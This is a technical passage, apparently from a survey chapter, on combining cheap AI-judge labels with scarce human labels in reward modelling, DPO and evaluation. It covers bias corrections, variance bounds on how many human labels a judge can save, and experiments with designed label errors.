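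### When different models wrote the responses

Human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset, with responses from a different model. The judge's average bias on those responses may differ from its bias on the new ones. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled pair by

w = (new model's probability of response 1 / old model's probability of response 1) × (the same ratio for response 2).

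Suppose the judge is biased towards bulleted lists. The old model wrote a list 10% of the time and the new one does so 40% of the time. If the two models are otherwise alike, the weights are:

| Human-labelled pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | 1% | 16 | 16% |
| One list | 18% | 2.67 | 48% |
| No list | 81% | 0.44 | 36% |

The last column matches what the new model would produce, but the result now depends heavily on the few pairs with lists. By the usual formula for weighted averages, 1,000 human labels with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 250 with equal weights.

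Real responses can produce far more extreme weights, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If the new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 1% more likely than the old model did, the whole answer becomes 7.3 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of 53. The method also works only if the old model had some chance of writing every response that the new one writes, since weighting can't replace pairs that people never saw.

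When the old model's probabilities are unknown, Xia and colleagues estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pairs apart. Errors in the weights matter only for pairs on which the judge and people disagree, because the other pairs add nothing to the correction.

### What the debiased methods guarantee

For debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the ideal one. Under extra conditions on the set of candidate policies, and leaving out a constant, the bound is

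(1/(βε)) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)].

Here v measures how complex the set of policies is, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. For a fixed value of the middle term, the number of human labels is proportional to ν. A better judge can reduce that number only so far, because any judge will disagree with people at least 27% of the time on pairs where people split 73 to 27.

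The bound is useful only for showing what the shortfall depends on, because it is too large to estimate the shortfall's size. It divides by ε, a lower limit on the probability that the starting policy gives to any response. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so ε can be no larger than 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

Their second method builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which avoids the Bradley-Terry model. IPO trains a policy to produce responses that people would often prefer to those of a fixed reference policy, with the usual penalty for moving away from that policy. The debiased version, DIPO, first estimates the current policy's win rate by having the judge compare fresh responses from the two policies. It then corrects this rate using the human-labelled pairs, weighted by how likely the two policies are to write them. If the judge gives the policy a 65% win rate and the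 weighted human labels show that this is 8 points too high, the corrected rate is 57%.

Xia and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in the limit of large samples. The guarantee covers evaluation of a fixed policy. It also requires that

- the cheap comparisons vastly outnumber the human labels;
- the correction uses the judge's exact probabilities, since yes-or-no labels add noise that stays about as large as the main error;
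- the judge's probabilities approach people's as the data grow.

A judge with a lasting bias does not meet the last condition. If the weights are known, the corrected win rate still converges to the right value, but it may not be the most precise estimate.

The paper proves a separate bound on a learned policy's shortfall in win rate. Its human-label term is √(v/n), without the factor ν, so by this bound a better judge does not reduce the number of human labels needed. The bound also includes a term for how far training stops short of the best candidate policy, and this term may not vanish with more training steps.

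### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction always carries the noise of the small human-labelled set. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, reduce this noise by correcting only part of the bias. At every training step, their method combines three average gradients:

- g₁, from human labels on n pairs;
- g₂, from cheap labels on the same n pairs;
- g₃, from cheap labels on N other pairs.

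The combined gradient is

a × g₁ + b × g₃ + (1 − a − b) × g₂.

Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased estimators described above, with b as λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 amounts to training on the N cheap labels alone. If B is the size of the difference between the true average gradients for cheap and human labels, the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B, and b affects only its variance.

With unlimited cheap labels and the best b, the expected squared error of the combined gradient is

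(1 − a)² × B² + a² × S/n.

S is the part of the variance of human-label gradients that cheap-label gradients on the same pairs cannot predict. It equals σ² − C²/σ_f², where σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the two kinds of gradient and C is their covariance. The error is smallest when

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

and it is then a × S/n. The best unbiased estimator has an error of S/n. With S = 1, the formulas give:

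| n | B² | Best a | Error | Error of best unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.0001 |

In the second row, half of the remaining error is bias and half is noise. The error in the first row reaches zero only with unlimited cheap labels from an unbiased source.

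The smallest error can also be written as S/(n + S/B²). Accepting some bias therefore reduces the error as much as adding S/B² human labels would, whatever n is. If S = 1 and B² = 0.01, that is equivalent to 100 extra labels, which doubles the effective number of labels when n = 100 but increases it by only 1% when n = 10,000. If B² = 1 instead, it is equivalent to one extra label.

These counts apply to one training step, where n is the number of human-labelled pairs in a batch. Averaging over many steps with fresh pairs reduces the noise but not the bias. In the second row, each step has a bias of 0.05 and noise of about the same size. After 100 steps, the noise in the average gradient has fallen to 0.005, while the bias is still 0.05. The best values for a single step can therefore put too little weight on human labels over a long run. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that the bias persists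 whenever a stays below 1, and describe a variant that removes it gradually.

### How training finds the weights

The best a depends on B and S, which nobody knows in advance. For reward models and DPO, Frankel and colleagues adjust a and b during training. After each step, the program

1. calculates the squared length of the combined gradient as a function of a and b;
2. subtracts a correction, estimated by splitting the human-labelled pairs into two halves;
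3. moves a and b slightly in the direction that lowers the result, using a standard method called AdaGrad, and keeps a between 0 and 1.

Without the correction, the program could favour a combination just because it produced a short gradient. For example, if the gradients from the cheap and human labels pointed in opposing directions, mixing them would shorten the combined gradient and look like an improvement. With the correction, the result differs from the true squared error, on average, only by an amount that does not depend on a or b. Frankel and colleagues prove that the extra error per step, compared with the best fixed pair of weights, shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. The added computation is small, just one more backward pass through the network for the human-labelled batch.

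They use a different approach for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy generates new answers at every step, so the best weights can change quickly. The program therefore estimates B and the variances from each new batch and uses them to calculate a.

A single batch often contains too little information for this. In the second row of the table, B is 0.1, and the average of 100 human-label gradients has a standard error of at least 0.1, so noise can easily hide the bias. Mani and colleagues note that earlier methods for combining a biased and an unbiased estimate perform poorly when the bias is about 1/√n, which is also 0.1 here. Adjusting the weights gradually over many batches should reduce this problem if the bias changes slowly.

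### Splitting a budget between exact labels and preferences

Debiasing methods assume a fixed number of human labels, but a developer may also have to choose which kind to buy. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a case where people can give either an exact answer or a cheaper comparison. Two AI models first guess the answer to every item at no cost. For example, one might guess that an online request scores 12 for politeness on a scale from 1 to 25, and the other might guess 18. For one unit of money, a person says which guess is closer. If it is 18, the true score must be above 15. For ρ units, the person gives the exact score, which also reveals which guess was closer.

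Dong and colleagues use comparisons as the cheap signal, whereas in the rest of preference learning comparisons are the target. They also estimate a fixed quantity, such as how politeness varies with the use of words like "maybe", instead of training a policy.

They prove that some exact labels are indispensable. As the share of items with exact labels approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, unless the comparisons already contain everything relevant in the exact answers. Buying some comparisons is worthwhile if

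ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

Here e₁ measures the information an item gives about the target when it has an exact label, e₂ when it has a comparison, and e₃ when it has only the AI guesses. The rule compares the price of an exact label with how much more information it adds than a comparison does.

Suppose an exact label adds 8 units of information to the AI guesses and a comparison adds 4. Comparisons are then worth buying if an exact label costs more than twice as much as a comparison. If an exact label costs 10 and a comparison costs 1, a budget of 1,000 buys 100 exact labels. The best split is about 83 exact labels and 167 comparisons, which still spends most of the budget on exact labels. It lowers the variance by 20% compared with buying only exact labels, leaving aside the part that depends only on the total number of items. The same precision would take 125 exact labels on their own.

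The developer first needs a batch of exact labels to estimate the information values, and the method does not reuse this batch in the final estimate. For a small project, the extra labels could cancel the gain. Dong and colleagues also assume that people always judge correctly which guess is closer.

### What each method assumes

These methods assume little about how accurate the cheap source is, but they do make assumptions about where the human labels come from.

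| Method | Items with human labels | Prompts and responses | Cheap source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, original and tuned | Random sample | Same distribution in both sets | Not fitted to the human labels used for the correction |
| Debiased DPO (Xia and colleagues) | May come from an outside dataset | Same prompt distribution; weights correct for different responses | Also labels the human-labelled pairs |
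| DIPO | May come from an outside dataset | Same prompt distribution; human-labelled pairs must cover the responses of every candidate policy | Must approach human preferences for the efficiency result |
| Debiased DPO for images (Pham and colleagues) | Random sample | Same distribution in both sets | Not fitted to the same human labels |
| ABC-Align | Fresh random batch at each step | Same distribution in both sets | May be biased; a larger bias calls for a larger a |
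| Budget splitting | Chosen with known probabilities | One pool of items | Comparison follows exactly from the true answer |

A developer who selects pairs to save labels can easily lose the random sample that the correction needs. Suppose the judge overstates a chatbot's win rate by 20 points on the hardest tenth of pairs and by 5 points on the rest, or 6.5 points on average. If people label only the hard pairs, the correction subtracts 20 points and makes the estimated win rate 13.5 points too low, more than twice the original error. Developers can still use active selection if the correction weights each label by the inverse of its pair's chance of being selected, as described earlier.

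The human and cheap labels should cover the same distribution of prompts because Xia and colleagues' weights adjust only for differences in the responses. If the human labels come from casual chat and the cheap ones from medical questions, the measured bias is the judge's bias on casual chat, not on medical questions. The developer can avoid this by drawing both sets of prompts from the same pool.

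Training a judge on the same human labels used to measure its bias can make the bias look too small. A judge that has memorised 1,000 labels will match almost all of them, so its estimated bias will be close to zero even if it is wrong on a quarter of new pairs. Pham and colleagues warn of this when a model labels its own training data. Fitting the judge on one part of the human labels and measuring its bias on another avoids the problem, but leaves fewer labels for each.

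The bias measured on the shared items must also hold where the learner uses the correction, and training a policy can change it. Suppose a judge overstates the win rate by 5 points on the starting model's answers because they are a little long. If training makes the answers longer and the bias grows to 15 points, the old correction still leaves the win rate 10 points too high because of length.

DIPO recalculates its weights as the policy changes, but if the human-labelled pairs contain few long answers, those few get very large weights. The algorithm limits the weights to a fixed range, which reintroduces some bias, and the proofs do not cover this step. With GRPO, ABC-Align measures the bias on the policy's newest answers, which keeps the correction current but requires trusted scores for new answers at every step. If people provide those scores, longer training needs more human labels.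 Frankel and colleagues also allow a reward model fitted to human data to provide them, but then the correction cannot remove that model's own bias.

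## Proofs of how little a cheap label can save

Debiasing removes a judge's bias on average, but it can save only a limited number of human labels. The limit depends on the correlation between the cheap and human labels, and more cheap labels don't raise it. If an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels needed. These limits apply to estimates of an average, such as a win rate. A learner that fits a whole reward function can sometimes save more.

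### The correlation ceiling

With the best weight and unlimited cheap labels, the variance formula for a debiased average becomes

(Var(human)/n) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and cheap labels. The n human labels are then as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) would be without the judge. The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is the sample-efficiency factor. It is 1.3 when ρ = 0.5, about 2 when ρ = 0.7 and about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. The share of human labels saved is ρ² itself, so saving 90% of them takes a correlation of 0.95.

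The earlier example of 100 shared pairs shows why the saving is limited. People picked chatbot A in 56 of the 72 pairs where the judge picked A (78%), and in 4 of the 28 pairs where the judge picked B (14%). A's win rate is the average of these two percentages, weighted by how often the judge picks each chatbot. Unlimited cheap labels would determine the weights exactly, but only human labels can determine the percentages. The variance of people's choices within the two groups averages 0.159, compared with 0.24 across all 100 pairs. Cheap labels can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 0.24/0.159, or about 1.5.

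Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimate has lower variance than the tuned estimate when both the human and the judge labels are yes-or-no. Their proof has three unknowns: the true average, the judge's accuracy on items that people mark 1, and its accuracy on items that people mark 0. The Cramér-Rao inequality gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of the average can have, and the tuned estimate has exactly that variance. The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the estimate uses only the labels, not the content of the items.

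Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the best method for numerical judge scores first replaces each score with the average human label of items with that score. The ceiling on savings then depends on the correlation between human labels and these averages. This ceiling holds for large samples and applies to all estimates whose bias vanishes as the data grow.

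The same limit applies to estimating win rates. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) does this with control variates, an older simulation technique, and the reduction in variance again depends on how strongly AI preferences correlate with human ones.

Noise in human choices lowers this ceiling further. Suppose the better response wins 73% of comparisons, and two chatbots each write the better response half the time. A judge that always picks the better response then has a correlation of only 0.46 with people's choices, so the factor is 1.27. A judge that reported the exact probability of each choice would do no better, because the remaining variance comes from people's inconsistency.

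### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers a model whose answers are each scored 1 or 0. The goal is to estimate b, the share of answers that people would mark 1. The theorem assumes that the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but on no more than a share b of them. On a test with two options per question, where the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, the upper limit means that the judge would score no higher than the model. Developers often face this situation when they evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

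For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of the answers makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model. The most useful judge of this kind makes all its mistakes on right answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

Every accepted answer is right, so those answers contribute no variance. Half of the rejected answers are right, so the variance among them is 0.25. Because they make up a fifth of the total, the remaining variance is 0.05, which is smaller than the 0.09 for all the human labels by a factor of 1.8.

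An inequality in Dorner and colleagues' proof gives a tighter limit of 2b, where b is the model's accuracy. The factor is therefore at most 1.2 for a model that is right 60% of the time, and it can approach 2 only for a nearly perfect model.

The limit on savings is much lower if the model is right on every question the judge gets right, and on some others. Suppose the judge gets 80% of two-option questions right and grades models against its own answers. A model with 85% accuracy then scores 95%, because it differs from the judge only on the 5% of questions where it is right and the judge is wrong. A model with 90% accuracy scores 90%, and a perfect model scores 80%, so the ranking is reversed. Debiasing restores the correct order on average, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125 for any judge that is right more than half the time, and at most 1.012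 for this judge.

For numerical scores, such as the judge's probability that an answer is right, Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker result under a different condition. It covers only the tuned estimate, not every unbiased one. They first recalibrate the scores, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right. If the average probability that the recalibrated scores give to the actual outcome is no higher than b, the factor is again at most 2. Their proof bounds the correlation for recalibrated scores, so combining it with the large-sample result that Chen and colleagues describe extends the limit to other estimates that use only the judge's scores.

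With a judge that is better than the model, the saving can exceed a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/ε, or 8 for a quarter as many mistakes. The factor would be 4.5 if such a judge rejected all 100 wrong answers and only 25 right ones. Dorner and colleagues expect such judges where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. That is plausible for some tasks, but the theorem doesn't show which ones.

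The factor-of-two theorem seldom applies to comparisons between evenly matched chatbots. Each wins about half the time, so any judge that does better than chance agrees with people more often than either chatbot wins. That leaves only the correlation ceiling. If the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever chatbot people prefer, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, and reducing the number of human comparisons by a factor of more than 2 requires more than 85% agreement. People's choices may be too noisy for any judge to reach that rate.

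### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor from real correlations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key. The factor stayed below 2 except when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged.

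Using the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers always increased the factor. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Calculating the factor separately for each subject changed little. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only 6 of the 57 subjects.

They also tested preferences with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' answers. The factor came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. This is the more relevant test for preference learning, although it covers only one judge and win rates, not a reward learned from the comparisons.

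Newer judges have not produced larger savings on harder tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied AI agents that write patches for real software problems, using the projects' own tests in place of human labels. Three judges, including GPT-6 Sol, evaluated patches from 35 agents for 250 problems. For estimating one agent's success rate, the average savings factor was only 1.13. The median share of failed patches accepted ranged from 40% to 66% across judges, and failed patches from stronger agents were more convincing. A stronger judge may therefore bring little improvement if the answers also become more convincing.

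### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The saving is often even smaller when a developer wants to measure how much better one model is than another. Two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. These tasks cancel out, so the difference between the versions depends only on the tasks where their results differ. A judge that only recognises easy tasks can correlate well with each version's results but help little in comparing them.

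Li proves a formula for this effect. It assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both versions, that each verdict depends on the outcomes only through its own version's result, and that both versions' results and the judge's errors vary equally. Then

(factor for the difference − 1) = (factor for one version − 1) × (1 − r)/(1 − rₑ).

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.6 and the errors are uncorrelated, a savings factor of 1.5 for measuring one version falls to 1.2 for measuring the difference between the two. Correlated errors make this loss smaller because they also partly cancel when one version's score is subtracted from the other's.

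In Li's software data, r was 0.615 and the factor for differences was 1.08. With 80 tested problems, the tuned correction narrowed the average 95% confidence interval from 14.9 to 14.2 percentage points, while the untuned correction widened it to 19.8. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels, the average factors were 1.64 for a single agent and 1.30 for a difference.

Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that a judge may predict differences between two models well even if its absolute scores correlate only moderately with the truth. For example, a judge might be too strict on hard questions but equally strict with both models, so its errors cancel in the comparison.

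### Agreement and correlation

Developers often report how often a judge agrees with people, but a high agreement rate guarantees neither a small bias nor a large saving. All four judges in this table agree with people on 90% of answers:

| Model's true score | What the judge does | Score from judge | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accepts everything | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | Rejects all wrong answers and a ninth of right ones | 80% | 1.8 |
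| 94.7% | Accepts a random 94.7% of answers | 94.7% | 1 |
| 50% | Gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% | 50% | 2.8 |

The first two judges are wrong about the model's score by 10 points in opposite directions. The third has no bias, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. A developer who knew this judge was unbiased could use its average. Without that knowledge, estimating the bias takes as many human labels as estimating the score directly.

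Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can still bias a model's score by up to 10 points in either direction, so two models can be ranked in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Even 99% agreement guarantees the right order only for gaps above 2 points. These are worst cases, and judges often rank models correctly with much lower agreement. In one experiment, a judge with random errors and only 60% accuracy left the MMLU ranking almost unchanged.

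Balanced agreement is a better guide. It is the average of the judge's accuracy on answers that people accept and on answers that people reject. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its balanced agreement is 50%, the same as guessing. If B is the balanced agreement, Dorner and colleagues prove that

4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|.

When half the answers are right and B is 90%, ρ² is at least 0.64 and the ceiling is at least 2.8. In the paper's experiments, the actual factor was usually much closer to the lower limit than the upper one.

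High agreement can even make mistaken conclusions more likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to test what happens when standard significance tests are run on uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise.

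### Estimating the weight from few labels

The ceiling does not account for the error from estimating the weight with few human labels. For normally distributed labels, Mani and colleagues give a threshold correlation of 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels, so the threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels. At that correlation, the ceiling is a 4% saving, but the error in the weight cancels all of it.

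Their variance formula also gives the efficiency factor for any number of human labels, assuming unlimited cheap ones:

(n − 1) / (n − (n − 2)ρ²).

| Correlation | n = 10 | n = 27 | n = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 4.80 | 5.26 |

A factor below 1 means the developer would do better to ignore the judge. With a good judge, estimating the weight reduces the saving, but most of it remains once there are a few dozen human labels.

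Developers can't reliably tell from the human labels whether the judge is good enough. With 27 labels and a true correlation of zero, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, the same size as the threshold, so a useless judge will often appear to pass. Mani and colleagues conclude that developers need some prior reason to believe that the cheap labels are informative.

Real data can require more human labels than the bell-curve formula predicts before cheap labels improve an estimate. Mani and colleagues tested cheap labels based on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins. The correlation was 0.81, for which the formula gives a minimum of 4 human labels. They needed about 10, or about 20 when they used separate halves of the labels for the weight and the estimate. With 20 labels and no split, the confidence intervals contained the true value only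 87% of the time.

### Planning the number of human labels

A developer who knows roughly how well a judge predicts human labels can calculate in advance how many to collect. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) starts from n*, the number of human labels that the study would need without a judge. If the judge scores N items in total and people label a random n of them, the required n is

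N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. People then have to label 93 items out of 400, or 65 out of 2,000. Even with unlimited cheap labels, they would have to label n*(1 − ρ²) = 60 items. If ρ² were 0.1, that minimum would be 180.

Choosing n this way is risky if ρ² comes from a small pilot study. If the true ρ² in this example is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 human labels and 2,000 judge scores are equivalent to 126 human labels, not the intended 200.

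People can also label more of the items on which the judge is less reliable. Kim considers 1,000 items, where ρ² is 0.8 for half and 0.3 for the rest. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Labelling the same share of each half would take about 101. Across the cases Kim examined, this kind of allocation saved at most 12.9%.

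For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues calculate ρ² from the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers and the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones saves 49% of the human labels if the model is right half the time. The same judge saves 31% if the model is right 90% of the time, and 10% if the model is right 98% of the time. A judge can therefore save fewer labels as the model improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

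Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor below 0.2. With unlimited cheap labels, judges at these two values reduce the number of human labels needed by factors of 1.67 and 1.25. The right cut-off also depends on the price of human labels, since even a 20% saving can be worthwhile when each label takes a specialist an hour.

### Learning a reward function instead of an average

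The theorems above set limits for estimating a single average, but a reward function can have many unknown weights. In that case, cheap labels can save human labels by leaving fewer unknowns to estimate from people's choices.

In the earlier example of the student doctor and the expert, the student's labels left one multiplier to learn instead of five weights. This cut the number of expert comparisons by a factor of 5, on pairs where the better response wins 73% of the time. When estimating a win rate with the same amount of noise, even a perfect judge can't cut the number of comparisons by more than a factor of 1.27. The expert's choices are as noisy as before, but they have to provide much less information.

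Bastani proved a saving of this kind over ordinary least squares, while Zhu, de Souza and colleagues compared only upper bounds. Both results need strong assumptions about shared structure. Whether AI judges and people meet those assumptions is an empirical question.

Extra assumptions can also reduce the lowest possible variance of simpler estimates. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proves this for an independence assumption added to the usual set-up. The guarantee does not apply if the assumption is wrong.

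Without shared structure, the limits for a debiased reward model are probably similar to those for an average, but depend on the correlation between gradients instead of labels. Mani and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated weight also add noise to the average gradient. But they don't derive an exact threshold for the learned parameters, and Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit doesn't cover reward functions or policies.

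### Accepting bias to save more

Biased estimates are also outside these theorems, and the possible saving is unlimited if the developer already knows the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge picks chatbot A in 93.3% of the pairs where people prefer A and in 40% of the pairs where they prefer B. If it picks A in 70% of new pairs, A's win rate w must satisfy

0.933w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.70,

which gives 56%, without any new human labels. But if the second error rate is really 35%, the true win rate is 60%, and more cheap labels will not correct the mistake.

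*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction of this kind, which still works when the share of good answers changes if the judge's error rates stay the same. Li tested whether error rates measured on one version of a software agent could correct the judge's scores for the next. The correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad patches, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38, so small changes in the error rates caused large errors in the result.

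A more cautious method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), uses the human labels to limit the judge's error rates to a plausible range. It then finds the model's failure rate, and the error rates within that range, that best fit all the labels. Its squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered squared error by up to 30%, equivalent to about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The paper's formulas for bias and variance assume fixed error rates, so the evidence for gains with estimated ranges comes from experiments, not from a proof.

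## Experiments with simulated annotators and designed errors

The limits on estimating an average do not determine how many human labels a cheap source can save when a learner fits a whole reward function or policy. Researchers can measure this saving by designing the cheap source's errors. They start with a dataset in which every pair already has a label, keep a small share of those labels, and replace the rest with less reliable ones. The original labels, called target labels, stand in for human labels, whether or not people made them.

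### A teacher with a known bias

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align, which allows some bias in order to reduce noise, on an artificial task. The true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features. The learner had 50 target labels, which followed the true reward with a little random noise, and 5,000 cheap labels from a simulated teacher. The teacher's weights differed from the true ones by a random vector whose length μ ranged from 0 to 1.

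Up to μ = 0.4, ABC-Align ordered new pairs almost as well as a model trained on the cheap labels alone. It did better than a model trained on the target labels alone and two unbiased corrections. The gain was largest on pairs with small reward gaps, which a model can't learn to order reliably from 50 labels. At higher μ, the method put more weight on the target labels and its accuracy fell gradually.

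Even the most biased teacher in this test disagreed with the true reward on only about 7% of pairs. The true weights typically have a length of about 4.5, so adding a vector of length 1 turns them by about 13 degrees. At μ = 0.4, the teacher disagreed on about 3% of pairs. The method can therefore find good weights when the bias is small, but this test didn't include a judge that is wrong on a fifth of pairs.

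### Flipped labels

Frankel and colleagues then trained reward models on Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs of responses. They trained only the final layer, using fixed features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model. After setting aside 2,000 pairs for testing, they kept the target labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the rest (about 780, 3,900 or 7,800 pairs). For the pairs without target labels, they made cheap labels by copying the target labels and flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of them at random.

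ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations. In the hardest one, with 1% of the target labels and 20% flips, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the labelled-only baseline and 0.70 for PP-SSL, an unbiased correction that tunes only the weight on the cheap labels. With 5% flips, ABC-Align did better with 780 target labels than the labelled-only baseline did with 7,800, a saving of more than 90%.

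The errors in these cheap labels are purely random, so a large saving is unsurprising. On a pair near a tie, a label with a 20% chance of being wrong carries 36% as much information as a clean one, or (1 − 2 × 0.2)². The share is lower on pairs where one option is strongly preferred, but 77,000 noisy labels should still be worth many thousands of clean ones.

Naive pooling trailed ABC-Align by 3 to 7 points, although it should also work well here because random flips don't change which response wins more often. Frankel and colleagues attribute the gap to the bias of pooled labels. Another possible cause is that the methods learn at different speeds but all had the same number of training steps.

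The size of the advantage is also uncertain because ABC-Align did worse in a separate test that should have been easier than the hardest setting of the main experiment. With 5% of the target labels and 10% flips, it reached only about 0.68, nine points below its result in that setting. It still beat PP-SSL, which reached 0.64.

### From reward models to policies

The saving was similar when Frankel and colleagues trained a whole language model with DPO. They used UltraFeedback Binarized, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs, and flipped 10% of the cheap labels. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which the trained policy favours the preferred response.

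With 5% of the target labels, or about 2,900, ABC-Align reached 0.72. The labelled-only baseline reached 0.64 with 5%, 0.66 with 10% and 0.68 with 30%, or about 17,400 labels. ABC-Align therefore needed at most a sixth as many target labels to reach 0.68. But PP-SSL also beat 0.68 with 5%, and naive pooling reached 0.67. Most of the reduction came from having 55,000 cheap labels that were 90% correct, and simpler methods would have achieved that much too.

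Six times as many labels also raised the labelled-only model's accuracy by only four points, so a small change in accuracy changes the estimated saving a lot. If that model had scored 0.66 instead of 0.64 with 5% of the labels, it would have gained nothing from doubling them, and matching its 10% result would have shown no saving. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 0.66 has a standard error of about one point, before counting variation between training runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cheap labels helped than of how many labels they saved.

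In a third experiment, the target signal was an automatic check of answers to school mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the problems without a check. The language model was trained with GRPO, which generates new answers at every step. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when the check covered 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it covered 30%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind, and pooling and the labelled-only baseline scored lower still. The experiment used no human preferences, but the result suggests that the method can keep working as the language model changes during training.

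### A judge that agrees half the time

Frankel and colleagues also replaced the flipped labels with labels from weaker reward models, whose mistakes follow real patterns such as a preference for long answers. They kept 5% of the Skywork target labels, so the labelled-only baseline scored 0.66 throughout.

| Judge | Agreement with target labels | Naive pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
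| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random final layer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

With the last judge, which had learned nothing about preferences, ABC-Align scored 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the labelled-only baseline. Frankel and colleagues explain that their method shifts weight back to the target labels as the judge gets worse. That would prevent the collapse seen with naive pooling, but it doesn't explain the five-point gain, because a learner that ignored the judge completely should only match the baseline.

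The useless labels may have reduced overfitting, though this is only an inference. The final layer has about 3,000 weights, nearly as many as there were target labels, so a learner can easily fit the quirks of individual labels. Mixing in unrelated labels stops it from becoming too confident about any one pair. PP-SSL always gives the target labels full weight, so it can't benefit this way, and it gained nothing from this judge.

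A baseline trained only on the labelled data, with carefully tuned regularisation (the standard remedy for overfitting), would test this. If it also reached 0.71, half of the ten-point gain with the best judge would not depend on how well that judge predicts preferences. Differences between training runs are another possible explanation, and may also be why ABC-Align scored higher with the judge at 74% agreement than with the one at 82%.

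### Who made the target labels

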